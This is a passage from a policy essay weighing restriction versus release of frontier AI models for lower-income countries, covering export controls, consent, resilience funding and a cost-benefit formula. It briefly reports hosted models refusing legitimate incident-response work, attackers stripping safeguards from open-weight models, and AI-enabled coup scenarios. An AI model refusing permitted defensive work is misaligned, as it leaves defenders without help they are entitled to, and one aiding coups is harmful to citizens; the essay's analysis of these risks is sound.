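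Controls on computing power are more likely to work, because a cluster of thousands of chips is far harder to hide or borrow than an account. VOA cites reports that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, could slip into 2027 partly because of the November rule, and that Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both forecasts come from unnamed people close to the companies. GLM-5.5 was already due in November, the month the rule took effect, so the rule probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Chinese developers have some Nvidia chips at home and are learning to train on Huawei's, and the analyst Paul Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether those chips can replace computing power lost to the controls.

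Even a real delay helps only organisations that can use the time to repair their systems. It also makes developers in Kampala and Bengaluru wait for the same model, because a control on training delays it both for people who would attack a hospital and for people who would build something for one.

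## Who has the right to decide?

Officials in Washington suspended Fable, and officials in Beijing drafted export controls, without first consulting Kenya or India. Companies that released models worldwide didn't consult them either. Whether access is restricted or opened, outsiders make a decision that people in lower-income countries have to live with. Whether they are entitled to make it depends largely on who would suffer if it went wrong.

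### Risks that people didn't choose

The moral case for restriction starts with harm to people who never use the model. If a gang abroad uses an open-weight model to rob a savings group in Kinshasa, the group's members had no part in the decision to publish the weights and may have gained nothing from it. John Stuart Mill, a prominent defender of individual liberty, thought the only good reason to restrict it was to prevent harm to others.

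If everyone exposed to a risk had a veto, though, almost no new technology would be allowed. Governments license cars without asking every pedestrian. Withholding a model also affects people who had no say in the decision, such as a patient whose clinic would have caught a mistake with the model's help.

A more workable test is whether the people exposed to a risk share in the benefits, and whether someone took reasonable care to keep the risk low. Road traffic mostly passes the first part, since pedestrians also ride buses and buy goods delivered by lorry. By Microsoft's estimate, about a third of people in the Global South are offline. They can't use a chatbot, but a cyberattack could still close their local hospital. The argument from harm to third parties is therefore strongest when those third parties are the people with the least access to AI.

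Supporters of restriction also argue that developers share responsibility for misuse. A criminal who misuses a model is to blame for the crime, but we often hold suppliers partly responsible for misuse they could have foreseen and easily prevented. AI developers can foresee misuse better than most suppliers because they test for it before release.

A developer's responsibility for publishing model weights depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose it publishes them six months before a rival would have published something equally capable. The developer is responsible for the six months of added misuse, not for every later crime committed with such models. Likewise, it can take credit for only six months of the benefits. Some developers argue that their own release makes no difference because a rival's will soon follow, but if every developer acts on that argument, the capability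 spreads much earlier than it had to.

Developers owe this care to possible victims wherever they live. That duty is a good reason to watch for abuse and to test safeguards in Swahili, but it doesn't obviously give a company the authority to decide for a whole country.

### Whose risk is it?

Opponents of restriction answer that people in poorer countries are entitled to weigh these risks for themselves, and that it is paternalistic for outsiders to decide for them. In philosophy, paternalism means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good, so the charge fits restrictions meant to protect people in those countries much better than restrictions meant to protect others.

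The argument for letting users decide is strong when a restriction is meant to protect the users themselves. Some struggling Kenyan business owners did worse after getting an AI assistant. A developer could prevent this by refusing to serve Kenya, but these owners are adults who run businesses, and owners in Ohio take bad advice from chatbots too. Telling the Kenyan owners about the result would respect their judgement more than blocking them. Outsiders are also likely to misjudge such risks, because they see how often a chatbot is wrong and forget that a village health worker would often have no answer at all without it.

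The charge of paternalism is weaker when users endanger other people in their own country, because stopping a fraudster from robbing pensioners isn't paternalism towards the fraudster. But Kenya has a parliament, courts and regulators that can decide how much risk of this kind to accept, and a foreigner who decides for them overrules a political community. This objection from self-determination counts against a foreign government that forbids the sale of AI to Kenya "for Kenya's sake" when Kenya's own institutions are able to act, but it doesn't oblige a company to sell there.

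The charge has little force when the harm crosses a border. Hospitals in Uganda and Germany both have a legitimate interest in what a gang in another country can do to them. An engineered virus is the extreme case, because the outbreak could reach countries that had wanted more caution, and the right to risk your own life doesn't include risking other people's. But such harm could start in Boston as easily as in Kampala, so it is a reason to restrict a dangerous ability everywhere, not only in poor countries.

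It is also unfair to refuse a Kenyan engineer access that an American with the same purpose and record can have. Judging people by nationality might be defensible if nationality predicted misuse well, but only two of the six African operations that Anthropic described appeared to be local. A universal delay treats both engineers alike, but it still does more harm in poorer countries, where patients are less likely to have a doctor while they wait for a better medical model.

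Releasing a model, like restricting one, is a decision made on other people's behalf. A company that publishes weights after checking only that American banks can cope has decided what risks the Congolese will run. Asking that company to consider the Congolese would be an odd thing to call paternalism. Giving the people affected some say is a better remedy, both for the complaint that restriction is paternalistic and for the complaint that release imposes risks on them.

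### What governments have asked for

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first in a developing country. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed the summit's closing statement, the New Delhi Declaration, but India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN fund for rural development. The ministry's list includes the US, China and Russia. It has only 12 African countries, and Nigeria, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo are not among them.

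The signatories agreed that AI resources should be more affordable, so that every country can develop and use AI for its citizens. They also took note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for promoting access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. In diplomacy, "taking note" of a text means acknowledging it without committing to it. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter.

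On security, the signatories recognised the importance of secure systems, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that "enable innovation". Singh and colleagues point out that the text never uses the word "safety", whereas the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, used the term "AI safety" 15 times. The newer text also contains nothing about when a developer or government may withhold a model, or whom it should consult first. The Charter is to promote access "while respecting national laws", which allows for export controls. By the end of October, the US had temporarily cut foreigners off from two models and China had proposed licensing exports of its own models.

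The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought that American support for the Declaration showed how well it suited AI companies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell viewed the Declaration more favorably and hoped that countries would turn its voluntary promises into binding law.

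The Declaration is weak evidence that the developing world has rejected caution, because few African governments signed it and it commits its signatories to little. But it does show that a large developing country chose access when it had the chance to set the agenda.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in 2024, also treats AI mainly as a means of development, while accepting the need for regulation. The African Union Commission signed the statement from the 2025 Paris summit but is not on the New Delhi list. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that works on African policy, asks for both more protection and more access. It wants red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, and a fund for computing power in the Global South, particularly in fragile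 states, where supporters of caution are most worried about powerful models.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has taken a similar position. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* records his July 2026 speech in Geneva, in which he described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" and complained that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. He also said he hoped AI would reach poor villages much faster than penicillin and electricity had.

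At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, he wants it to include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to put the rules into practice. He doesn't want identical rules everywhere, and WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wants countries to be better able to test AI in their own conditions.

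So far this is only an appeal. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, and no named donors for a proposed fund of about $3 billion to build countries' capacity. But interest is growing. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 the year before.

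The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, made the most specific demands. She thinks an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to switch off a model it has bought. Self-determination in this debate usually means a right to have AI, but Mottley also wants a right to refuse it. Microsoft would profit if AI spread faster in the Global South. Its president, Brad Smith, wanted that to happen even though he acknowledged at the same summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

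### Do controls keep poorer countries poor?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that current American policy seeks security through scarcity, and that for the Global South this means enforced technological underdevelopment. When regulators judge a model's danger by the computing power used to train it, they hinder local developers, who then have to rent AI from foreign companies. The rules also miss weapons that need little computing. Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. Governments in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America buy surveillance tools that don't use language models at all.

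Gupta and Reddie would accept some controls, based on what tests show a system can do. They would count a system that can produce new attacks on software as weaponised, whatever its developer intended. Someone who agreed could support delaying a very capable open-weight model for everyone. Gupta and Reddie also don't measure how much development controls prevent.

The Chinese-led World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that technology controls haven't effectively stopped AI from spreading and make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. However, China proposed its own controls eleven months later.

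Supporters of open models add that openness lets poorer countries help make AI safe. A researcher in Nairobi who can examine and retrain a model may find and fix failures that its developer missed. According to an essay published by Brookings, an American think tank, this is partly true, but openness may not put African researchers on an equal footing. They depend on developers, who can change their minds about access, and one researcher, Sienka Dounia, said he met scepticism when he asked for access to models. Most also lack the hardware. In a study of data scientists who use the African platform Zindi, 1% had their own graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and 4% paid to use them in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free services. The essay recommends that African governments negotiate for access in agreements with leading AI countries, and that African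 researchers specialise in tests that others can't do, such as tests in local languages, so that they are hard to ignore.

African researchers also criticise their own governments for neglecting the risks. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect highly capable AI to do the most harm in countries with weak institutions, recurring armed conflict or economies that depend on manufacturing exports. Restricting local access to a model wouldn't protect export jobs from automation abroad.

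Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, and the AI strategies of the Union and 13 countries. Every strategy put a high priority on development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as low in six of the 13 national strategies and high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's. They found almost nothing about what they call structural risks, such as concentrated power, the loss of human oversight, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

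Many of the strategies do discuss cybercrime, disinformation and surveillance, which Iluobe and Selvan put in a separate category of "proximate" risks. Much of the case for caution is about such misuse, so African governments have thought about a good part of the danger, even if they rarely mention catastrophes.

However, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8% of the African states measured had any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. That supports the claim that defences are weak, but it doesn't show that foreigners should decide, because a government is entitled to put electricity ahead of the risk of rogue AI. The paper proposes an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. Iluobe and Selvan want African governments to join the bodies that set the rules for advanced AI. These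 researchers take the dangers seriously and want Africans to have a bigger part in managing them.

### When a government consents for its citizens

If a government agrees to accept a model, outsiders who overrode that decision whenever they disapproved would in effect be governing someone else's country. But a government's consent matters because it speaks for the people who will bear the risk, and it can't speak for people it intends to use the model against. In Mali, for example, the state's intelligence service was the customer for the surveillance platform built with Claude. Endorsing the New Delhi Declaration doesn't show that a government speaks for its people, since Iran and Myanmar both endorsed it.

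Segun and colleagues argue that Africa's history of foreign domination gives it every reason to insist on sovereignty. But they also point out that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and they describe activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and Uganda.

Some people go further and predict that AI-enabled coups will come first in developing countries. They think a model that refuses to help with a coup in Washington might help with one elsewhere. A foreign government or company could then back a small local group in return for minerals or access to a market. One precedent they cite is Guatemala, where in 1954 the CIA helped overthrow a president who had taken land from the American-owned United Fruit Company. They expect plotters in richer countries to copy whatever works.

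Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI might help plotters seize power. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Future plotters might get enough force by hacking a state's military robots. They might also have sole access to a model that could help with strategy, propaganda and finding weak points in the constitution.

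Using military robots to seize power is least likely in countries that have few of them, so it would probably happen first in rich countries. The prediction is more plausible for propaganda and legal manoeuvres, which don't need robots and are easier to get away with where courts and the press are weak. But it will be hard to test. Armies have seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and several other African countries since 2020, and someone involved in the next coup will very likely have used a chatbot for something. AI would have made a difference only if it did work that the plotters couldn't have got loyal officers to do.

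Much of the danger in these scenarios comes from exclusive access, so Davidson et al. (2025) recommend sharing frontier systems among several stakeholders and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. On this reasoning, a government shouldn't be the only one to decide who in its country gets a model, because it could give the model to the army and refuse it to journalists, courts and the opposition. Blocking the whole country could be just as bad, since a president with foreign allies would get around the restriction more easily than a newspaper would. It makes more sense to refuse particular uses, such as tracking political opponents, no matter who asks. A government can still decide whether its tax office runs on a foreign model, but its consent can't authorise a developer to help spy on dissidents.

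### Prior informed consent

There is already a procedure for asking a country before sending it something dangerous. For decades, companies sold pesticides abroad that their own governments had banned. In response, countries adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998. It took effect in 2004 and requires that importing countries have the chance to refuse certain hazardous chemicals before they arrive.

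The process usually begins when countries in two different regions have each banned or severely restricted a chemical. A developing country can also propose listing a pesticide that is causing harm under local conditions of use. Experts review the evidence, and the member countries decide by consensus whether to list the chemical. If they list it, each member receives a document on the risks and has nine months to accept imports, refuse them or set conditions. Exporting countries must make their companies comply with each member's decision. A country that refuses imports must refuse them from every supplier and stop producing the chemical for domestic use, so it can't use the procedure merely to protect local manufacturers.

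This answers the charge of paternalism well. The importing country still decides whether to accept a listed chemical, and it does so with information that a small ministry would struggle to gather itself. One weakness is that listing requires consensus, which has let a few countries, including the asbestos producers Russia and Kazakhstan, keep chrysotile asbestos off the list for about two decades.

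The procedure suits software poorly. Customs officers can stop a drum of pesticide at the border, and pesticide mostly harms people near where it is used. If Congo refused an open-weight model that Germany had accepted, people in Congo could still download it, and attackers abroad could still use it against them. To prevent this, Congo would need a veto over publication everywhere, and every other country would want the same veto.

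The procedure is also too slow. It allows nine months for an answer, which is longer than the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured between open-weight and hosted models. Developers also keep publishing altered versions of open-weight models, whereas a listed chemical does not change.

Consent works better for hosted models, because the company can stop serving a country whose government withdraws its agreement. Mottley wants roughly this power. But a government could also use it to cut off the opposition before an election, as some already do with the internet.

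The duty to inform would be easier to adapt. Before releasing a model, a developer could send its findings on the model's hacking abilities to every national cybersecurity response team, including the one in Kinshasa. Each team could then warn local banks and hospitals. This would not require giving any government a veto over the release.

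## What could be done besides withholding models, and how do the options compare?

The main alternative to withholding models is building countries' capacity to deal with the risks. A warning about a new model's hacking abilities, for example, helps Kinshasa only if somebody there has the staff and tools to act on it. Supporters of this approach think governments have badly neglected it.

### Resilience, and the objection that it takes too long

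In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to stay widely available, so they want defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails, and a society that relied on it has few other defenses. They compare AI with automated tools such as fuzzers, which look for flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but they came to be used mostly for defense, partly because defenders have better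 access to their own systems. In biology, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders whether or not the customer used AI.

The comparison with fuzzers is less reassuring for lower-income countries. Fuzzers help developers find bugs, but a hospital benefits only when it installs the repaired version.

The obvious objection is that nobody can build institutions as fast as companies release models. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, since they argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits how quickly AI has effects. That is reassuring about sudden job losses but worrying about misuse, because a ministry has to hire people and change its procedures before it can use a new model well, and an attacker doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers have this advantage, and that the US federal government is bad at the coordination resilience requires. Poorer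 governments are unlikely to find this coordination easier.

African experience with privacy law gives some idea of how long it takes to set up new regulators. According to *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026), 39 African countries have a working data protection authority, up from fewer than ten in 2015. That is a large increase, but it took about a decade. None of the bodies that Zimbabwe proposed in its 2026 AI strategy is operating yet.

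The objection is right about institutions, but it isn't a good argument for restriction either, because a six-month delay does almost nothing for a job that takes ten years. A delay that long can help with shorter jobs, such as moving a ministry's websites to a host that updates them automatically. Governments should start the slow work now regardless, and a developer that delays a model should be able to name the quick work it expects people to finish in the meantime.

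### Counting harm in weakly defended countries

Before releasing a model, a developer could estimate the harm it would add in countries with weak defences, as well as in its home market. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out a method that could be adapted for this. The method separates the harm a model adds from the harm that would happen anyway, then compares ways of releasing the model by how much they reduce the added harm. Using illustrative figures for cyberattacks, the paper found that as of June 2026 only internal use of the most advanced models clearly kept harm to an acceptable level. Access for trusted customers might also do so if independent audits showed that the checks and monitoring worked.

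Measuring harm only in total dollars can understate losses among poor people. If a gang steals $1,100 from a village savings group, the theft adds almost nothing to a worldwide total, but it may wipe out several families' savings. An assessment should therefore also count the people affected, or measure losses against their income.

Developers would do most of this work, and governments could require it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules, including European ones, already require companies to explain why they went ahead with a release. The same document could include a section on weakly defended countries. In September 2026, more than 20 national leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, called for mandatory safety testing and a possible UN-backed body to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight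 of frontier AI models* (2026). Such a body could set a common method. The direct cost, a few analysts and some country surveys, would be small compared with that of training a frontier model.

The closest current example is the framework that Gandhi and colleagues tried on Australia. They suggest that a developer could make the model refuse more requests if a country's cyber resilience is low. Assessors have also examined finished products in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an assessment of a system that advises farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Several organisations supply its data, models and services, so the assessors asked who would be responsible if a farmer got bad advice, a question they could not have answered by testing the underlying model.

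The main weakness is missing data. Without good figures on how quickly Congolese banks recover from attacks, a developer can choose assumptions that support the decision it already wanted to make. Publishing the assumptions would at least let Congolese banks dispute them.

### Testing safeguards in local languages

Before launching a model, developers could also check that it refuses harmful requests in Swahili or Bengali about as reliably as in English. Earlier tests found that models often don't. *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) recommends that researchers in lower-income countries focus on local problems like this instead of repeating work done elsewhere.

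Testing a model in more languages needn't cost much. If two speakers of each language graded its answers to 500 requests, each spending five minutes per answer, 25 languages would take about 2,100 hours, or a little more than one person's working year. At $20 an hour, the grading would cost about $42,000, plus the cost of writing the requests. Some of the requests should be harmless, because a model that refuses to answer ordinary questions about malaria in Kinyarwanda has also failed.

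The nearest current example is a set of voluntary promises that companies made at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) reports that the signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to test their systems in under-represented languages with help from local groups. But each company may choose which languages, tests and AI systems to include. The wording in Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) is about improving "AI performance and high-quality experiences". A company could keep this promise by making its model more fluent in Telugu without checking which requests it refuses in that language.

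Testing would help most against casual misuse of hosted models. A developer that found a serious failure could delay the launch for a few weeks to fix it. Even a thorough test does little about skilled attackers, who can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model in any language.

### Paying for response centres

National response teams can help victims whichever model the attacker used, but many are short of staff and equipment. Development banks, donor governments and AI companies could pay for both, while each country ran its own team. The Lawyers Hub, a policy organisation in Nairobi, and the French development agency AFD have proposed a $200 million fund for AI governance in Africa over five years. That fund wouldn't be for response teams, but to give an idea of scale, an equal split would provide about $740,000 a year for each of Africa's 54 countries.

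A single bad attack can cost far more than that. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) cites an estimate that the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica cost about 2.4% of the country's GDP, or more than $1.5 billion. The attack hit more than 20 government agencies in what was then an upper-middle-income country. It was an extreme case, and a better-funded response team would have prevented only part of the damage. But preventing an eighth of it would have saved almost as much as the whole African fund would cost.

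Sharing staff across a region would save money. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for weekends, holidays and sickness. Ten small countries would need 50 people to do this separately, whereas a shared night desk might need only ten or fifteen. The desk would also need a contact it could phone in each country who had the authority to disconnect a server. Kenya has called for investment in regional AI and cybersecurity capacity, according to The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*.

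An attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 shows which tools such a centre might need. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the site's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions with hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff instead did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive material inside the organisation. A response centre in Kampala should therefore have an open-weight model ready, even if the centre has passed the checks for a hosted one. It could also arrange emergency permission with a developer in advance.

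OpenAI's subsidy for defenders pays for tools but not staff. The US government's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is closer to a response centre. It checks reports of flaws found with AI's help and passes them to people who can repair the flaws. It has begun work but hasn't shown that it speeds up repairs.

The main weakness of this approach is that staff leave. A good analyst in Lilongwe can earn much more at a bank or abroad, and people trained under a five-year grant may have left by the sixth year. Paying competitive salaries for ten years would probably help more than buying better software for two years.

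### Making developers pay where they deploy

The original case for caution includes a proposal that developers commit to building resilience where they deploy their models, perhaps through local organisations. The proposal extends the idea of a windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to share very large profits. Its proponents suspect that poorer regions might gain more from technologies such as hardier crops or better antivirals than from cash. They also want AI companies to partner with local firms so that skilled people stay.

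Suppose each developer gave 1% of the revenue it earned in a country to that country's defences. A company that earned $500 million in India would pay $5 million there, and one that earned $200,000 in Congo would pay $2,000. Most of the money would go to large markets, although smaller ones may need more help. Pooling the contributions and distributing them by need would be better. A pool would also help with attacks from abroad, which can hurt people in countries where the developer has no customers.

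No current programme quite does this. Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants come nearest, since in both cases a developer pays for some defensive work, but neither ties the developer's contribution to where people use its models. Kapoor and Narayanan call these programmes important but insufficient, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses.

The main weakness is that developers have little reason to contribute voluntarily. As Commey points out, a company can profit from releasing a model while its misuse harms other people. It can also profit from restricting a model while the defenders who lose access are harmed. A voluntary contribution puts the company at a disadvantage against rivals that pay nothing, and the company can cancel it in a bad year. Governments could make payment a condition of large public contracts, but that wouldn't affect a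 developer that releases an open-weight model and sells nothing in the country.

### Bargaining over access, and building capacity at home

Lower-income countries could also try to make their access harder to cut off. In her Atlantic Council commentary, Yasmine Abdillahi considers four ways for African countries to do this. They could negotiate as a bloc through the African Union, require companies to host models locally, buy from Chinese suppliers, or build their own computing capacity.

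She thinks negotiation is the most urgent option because it could start now. Governments that bargain separately with Washington and the AI companies tend to accept poor terms. As a bloc, they could ask, for example, to be notified before a suspension or to have hospitals and response centres exempted. Talks would cost little beyond the salaries of a few good negotiators. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, treats the African Union's AI strategy as an example of how members could agree on priorities before international talks reach their final stages.

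However, African countries have a weak bargaining position. They can offer access to a growing market and to minerals the industry needs, but they have few alternatives if talks fail. The African Union also moves slowly, and its members want different things.

Local hosting protects a country less than one might expect. US export controls generally follow the company and its technology wherever the servers are, so an order like the one in June could switch off an American company's model on a server in Lagos. Requiring local servers may also persuade some companies to stay out of smaller markets. Chinese suppliers are often cheaper, but a country that switches to them still depends on a foreign government's goodwill. An open-weight model on locally owned servers would be the most secure option, wherever the model came from.

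Those servers are expensive. TechCabal's *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, has committed $100 million to the data-centre company Raxio, and Cassava Technologies plans to spend $700 million on AI computing across the continent. But a $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya is on hold, partly because it would need more electricity than Kenya can spare for one site.

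Some computing capacity is already opening. *AI Infrastructure Becomes Africa's Next Strategic Investment Battleground* (Mondaq, 2026) lists a large AI data centre in Lagos and a national one that Zambia is developing with Huawei. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the UN Development Programme and the mobile operators' association GSMA will work together on AI in Africa, with access to computing as a priority. Abdillahi thinks continental capacity could still take five to ten years.

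The World Bank advises the countries that are least ready for AI to rely mostly on foreign data centres for now and spend on electricity, broadband and basic skills. It suggests regional data centres for small countries that are further along. This advice makes economic sense, but it leaves the least ready countries exposed to a repeat of what happened in June. They could reduce that risk cheaply by renting enough local computing to run a small open-weight model for essential services, without trying to match what they use from abroad.

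### When is a restriction worth having?

None of these measures rules out restricting a model as well. A restriction is worth having if

*sH* + *D* > *bB*

where *H* is the harm the model would add during the period of the restriction, *s* is the share of that harm the restriction prevents, and *D* is the later harm that people avoid because they used the time to improve their defences. On the other side, *B* is the model's benefits during the same period and *b* is the share of them that people lose.

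Suppose *H* is 100, *B* is 300 and *D* is 10, all in the same unit. A general restriction prevents 20% of the harm and loses 15% of the benefits. Withholding only the riskiest abilities prevents as much harm but loses 2% of the benefits.

| | Harm avoided (*sH* + *D*) | Benefit lost (*bB*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General restriction, *H* = 100 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Riskiest abilities only, *H* = 100 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 6 | 24 |
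| General restriction, *H* = 400 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Riskiest abilities only, *H* = 400 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 6 | 84 |

The general restriction fails if *H* is 100 and passes if *H* is above 175. Another option may still be better. Even when *H* is 400, the narrower restriction has nearly twice the net gain of the general one.

Assuming that the narrower restriction prevents just as much harm may be optimistic, because a developer that wants *b* as low as 2% may have to leave some dangerous help available. But in this example, with *H* at 100, the narrower restriction would still pass if it were only a quarter as effective, avoiding 7.5 instead of 30.

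*H* is an expected value, so a small chance of a catastrophe can account for most of it. A 1% chance of a disaster with a harm of 30,000 would add 300, raising *H* from 100 to 400. Two people could agree about fraud, clinics and schools and still disagree about a general restriction because one of them thinks the model might help someone cause a pandemic. It might be more useful for them to discuss that probability than AI in poor countries generally.

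Better defences can also stop the general restriction from passing. If response centres and faster repairs cut *H* from 400 to 150, the restriction avoids 40 but costs 45.

### How substitutes change the sum

Good substitutes lower both *s*, because attackers can use another model, and *b*, because everyone else can too. Suppose an open-weight model gives both groups 80% of what the restriction took away. In the first row of the table, *s* falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and *b* from 0.15 to 0.03. *D* also falls, say from 10 to 2, because defenders gain less time. The restriction now avoids a loss of 6 and causes a loss of 9, so it still fails, but the stakes are much lower.

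The result changes when one group can switch to a substitute more easily than the other. If nurses can switch to another chatbot but attackers can't find an equally good hacking model, the restriction avoids 30 units of harm and loses 9 units of benefit. If attackers can switch but nurses can't, it avoids 6 and loses 45. The second case is a danger in lower-income countries, where a criminal gang may find it easier to set up a new model than a provincial hospital does.

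In Commey's model, defenders and sophisticated attackers each have a constant chance per year of getting an adequate substitute for a restricted AI model. The average waits, chosen for illustration, are about 1.43 years for defenders and 1.05 years for these attackers. After a year of restriction, about 50% of defenders and 39% of the attackers would still lack a substitute. If the AI model were equally useful to both groups, releasing it at the start would therefore add more to defenders' abilities by that date. But less skilled criminals have few other ways to get such a model, so they would gain almost its full value.

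A similar calculation helps assess *D*. Attackers who get a new model at the same time as defenders may be ready first, because finding and exploiting a flaw can be quicker than getting a repair to everyone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study that uses Mythos Preview as an example, shows how giving defenders the model first can reverse that order. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders work. Commey's formula, with the same average time for attackers, gives a defender who takes five months on average to put protection in place about a 60% chance of finishing within a six-month head start and before attackers get a substitute, compared with about 18% for a defender who takes two years on average.

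Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, came out best in some of them. Controlled access was best in about 8% of cases when the assumptions covered a narrow range and 32% when they covered a wide one. The model's results aren't estimates of the real world, and these percentages aren't probabilities, but they show how much the best policy depends on things nobody has measured well, such as how long different defenders need to get a substitute and how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work.

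### Comparing the options

The table below gives rough judgements for a hosted model a few months ahead of the best open-weight ones. On balance, regional restriction compares worst. The options can also be combined, since a short delay, for instance, does more good if someone is paying for repairs during it.

| Option | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Feasibility | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
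| Universal delay | Some, for a few months, if rivals also wait | Moderate but temporary, for everyone | Easy for one developer, hard for all of them | Developers or their home governments |
| Regional restriction | Little, since attackers can work from elsewhere or switch models | Large in the blocked country | Easy to order for hosted models, impossible once weights are public | Foreign governments or developers |
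| Vetted access | Moderate, mainly against less skilled attackers | Small for most people, larger for defenders who can't pass the checks | Already in use for hosted models | Developers, sometimes with the US government |
| Release assessments that count weakly defended countries | Depends on what developers change as a result | Little, unless they lead to a long delay | Possible now, but with poor data | Developers, or regulators that require them |
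| Safeguard tests in local languages | Modest, mainly casual misuse of hosted models | Little, if testers also look for needless refusals | Cheap and quick | Developers, with local testers |
| Tools and staff for response centres | Potentially large, whichever model attackers use | None | Slow, and dependent on steady funding | National governments and donors |
| Developer funding for resilience | Depends on the amount and where it goes | None directly | Easy to promise, hard to enforce | Developers, unless governments require it |
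| Collective bargaining, local hosting and regional computing | Little misuse, but fewer sudden losses of access | Little, unless hosting rules keep companies out | Talks could start now; computing may take five to ten years | The African Union, its members and their suppliers |
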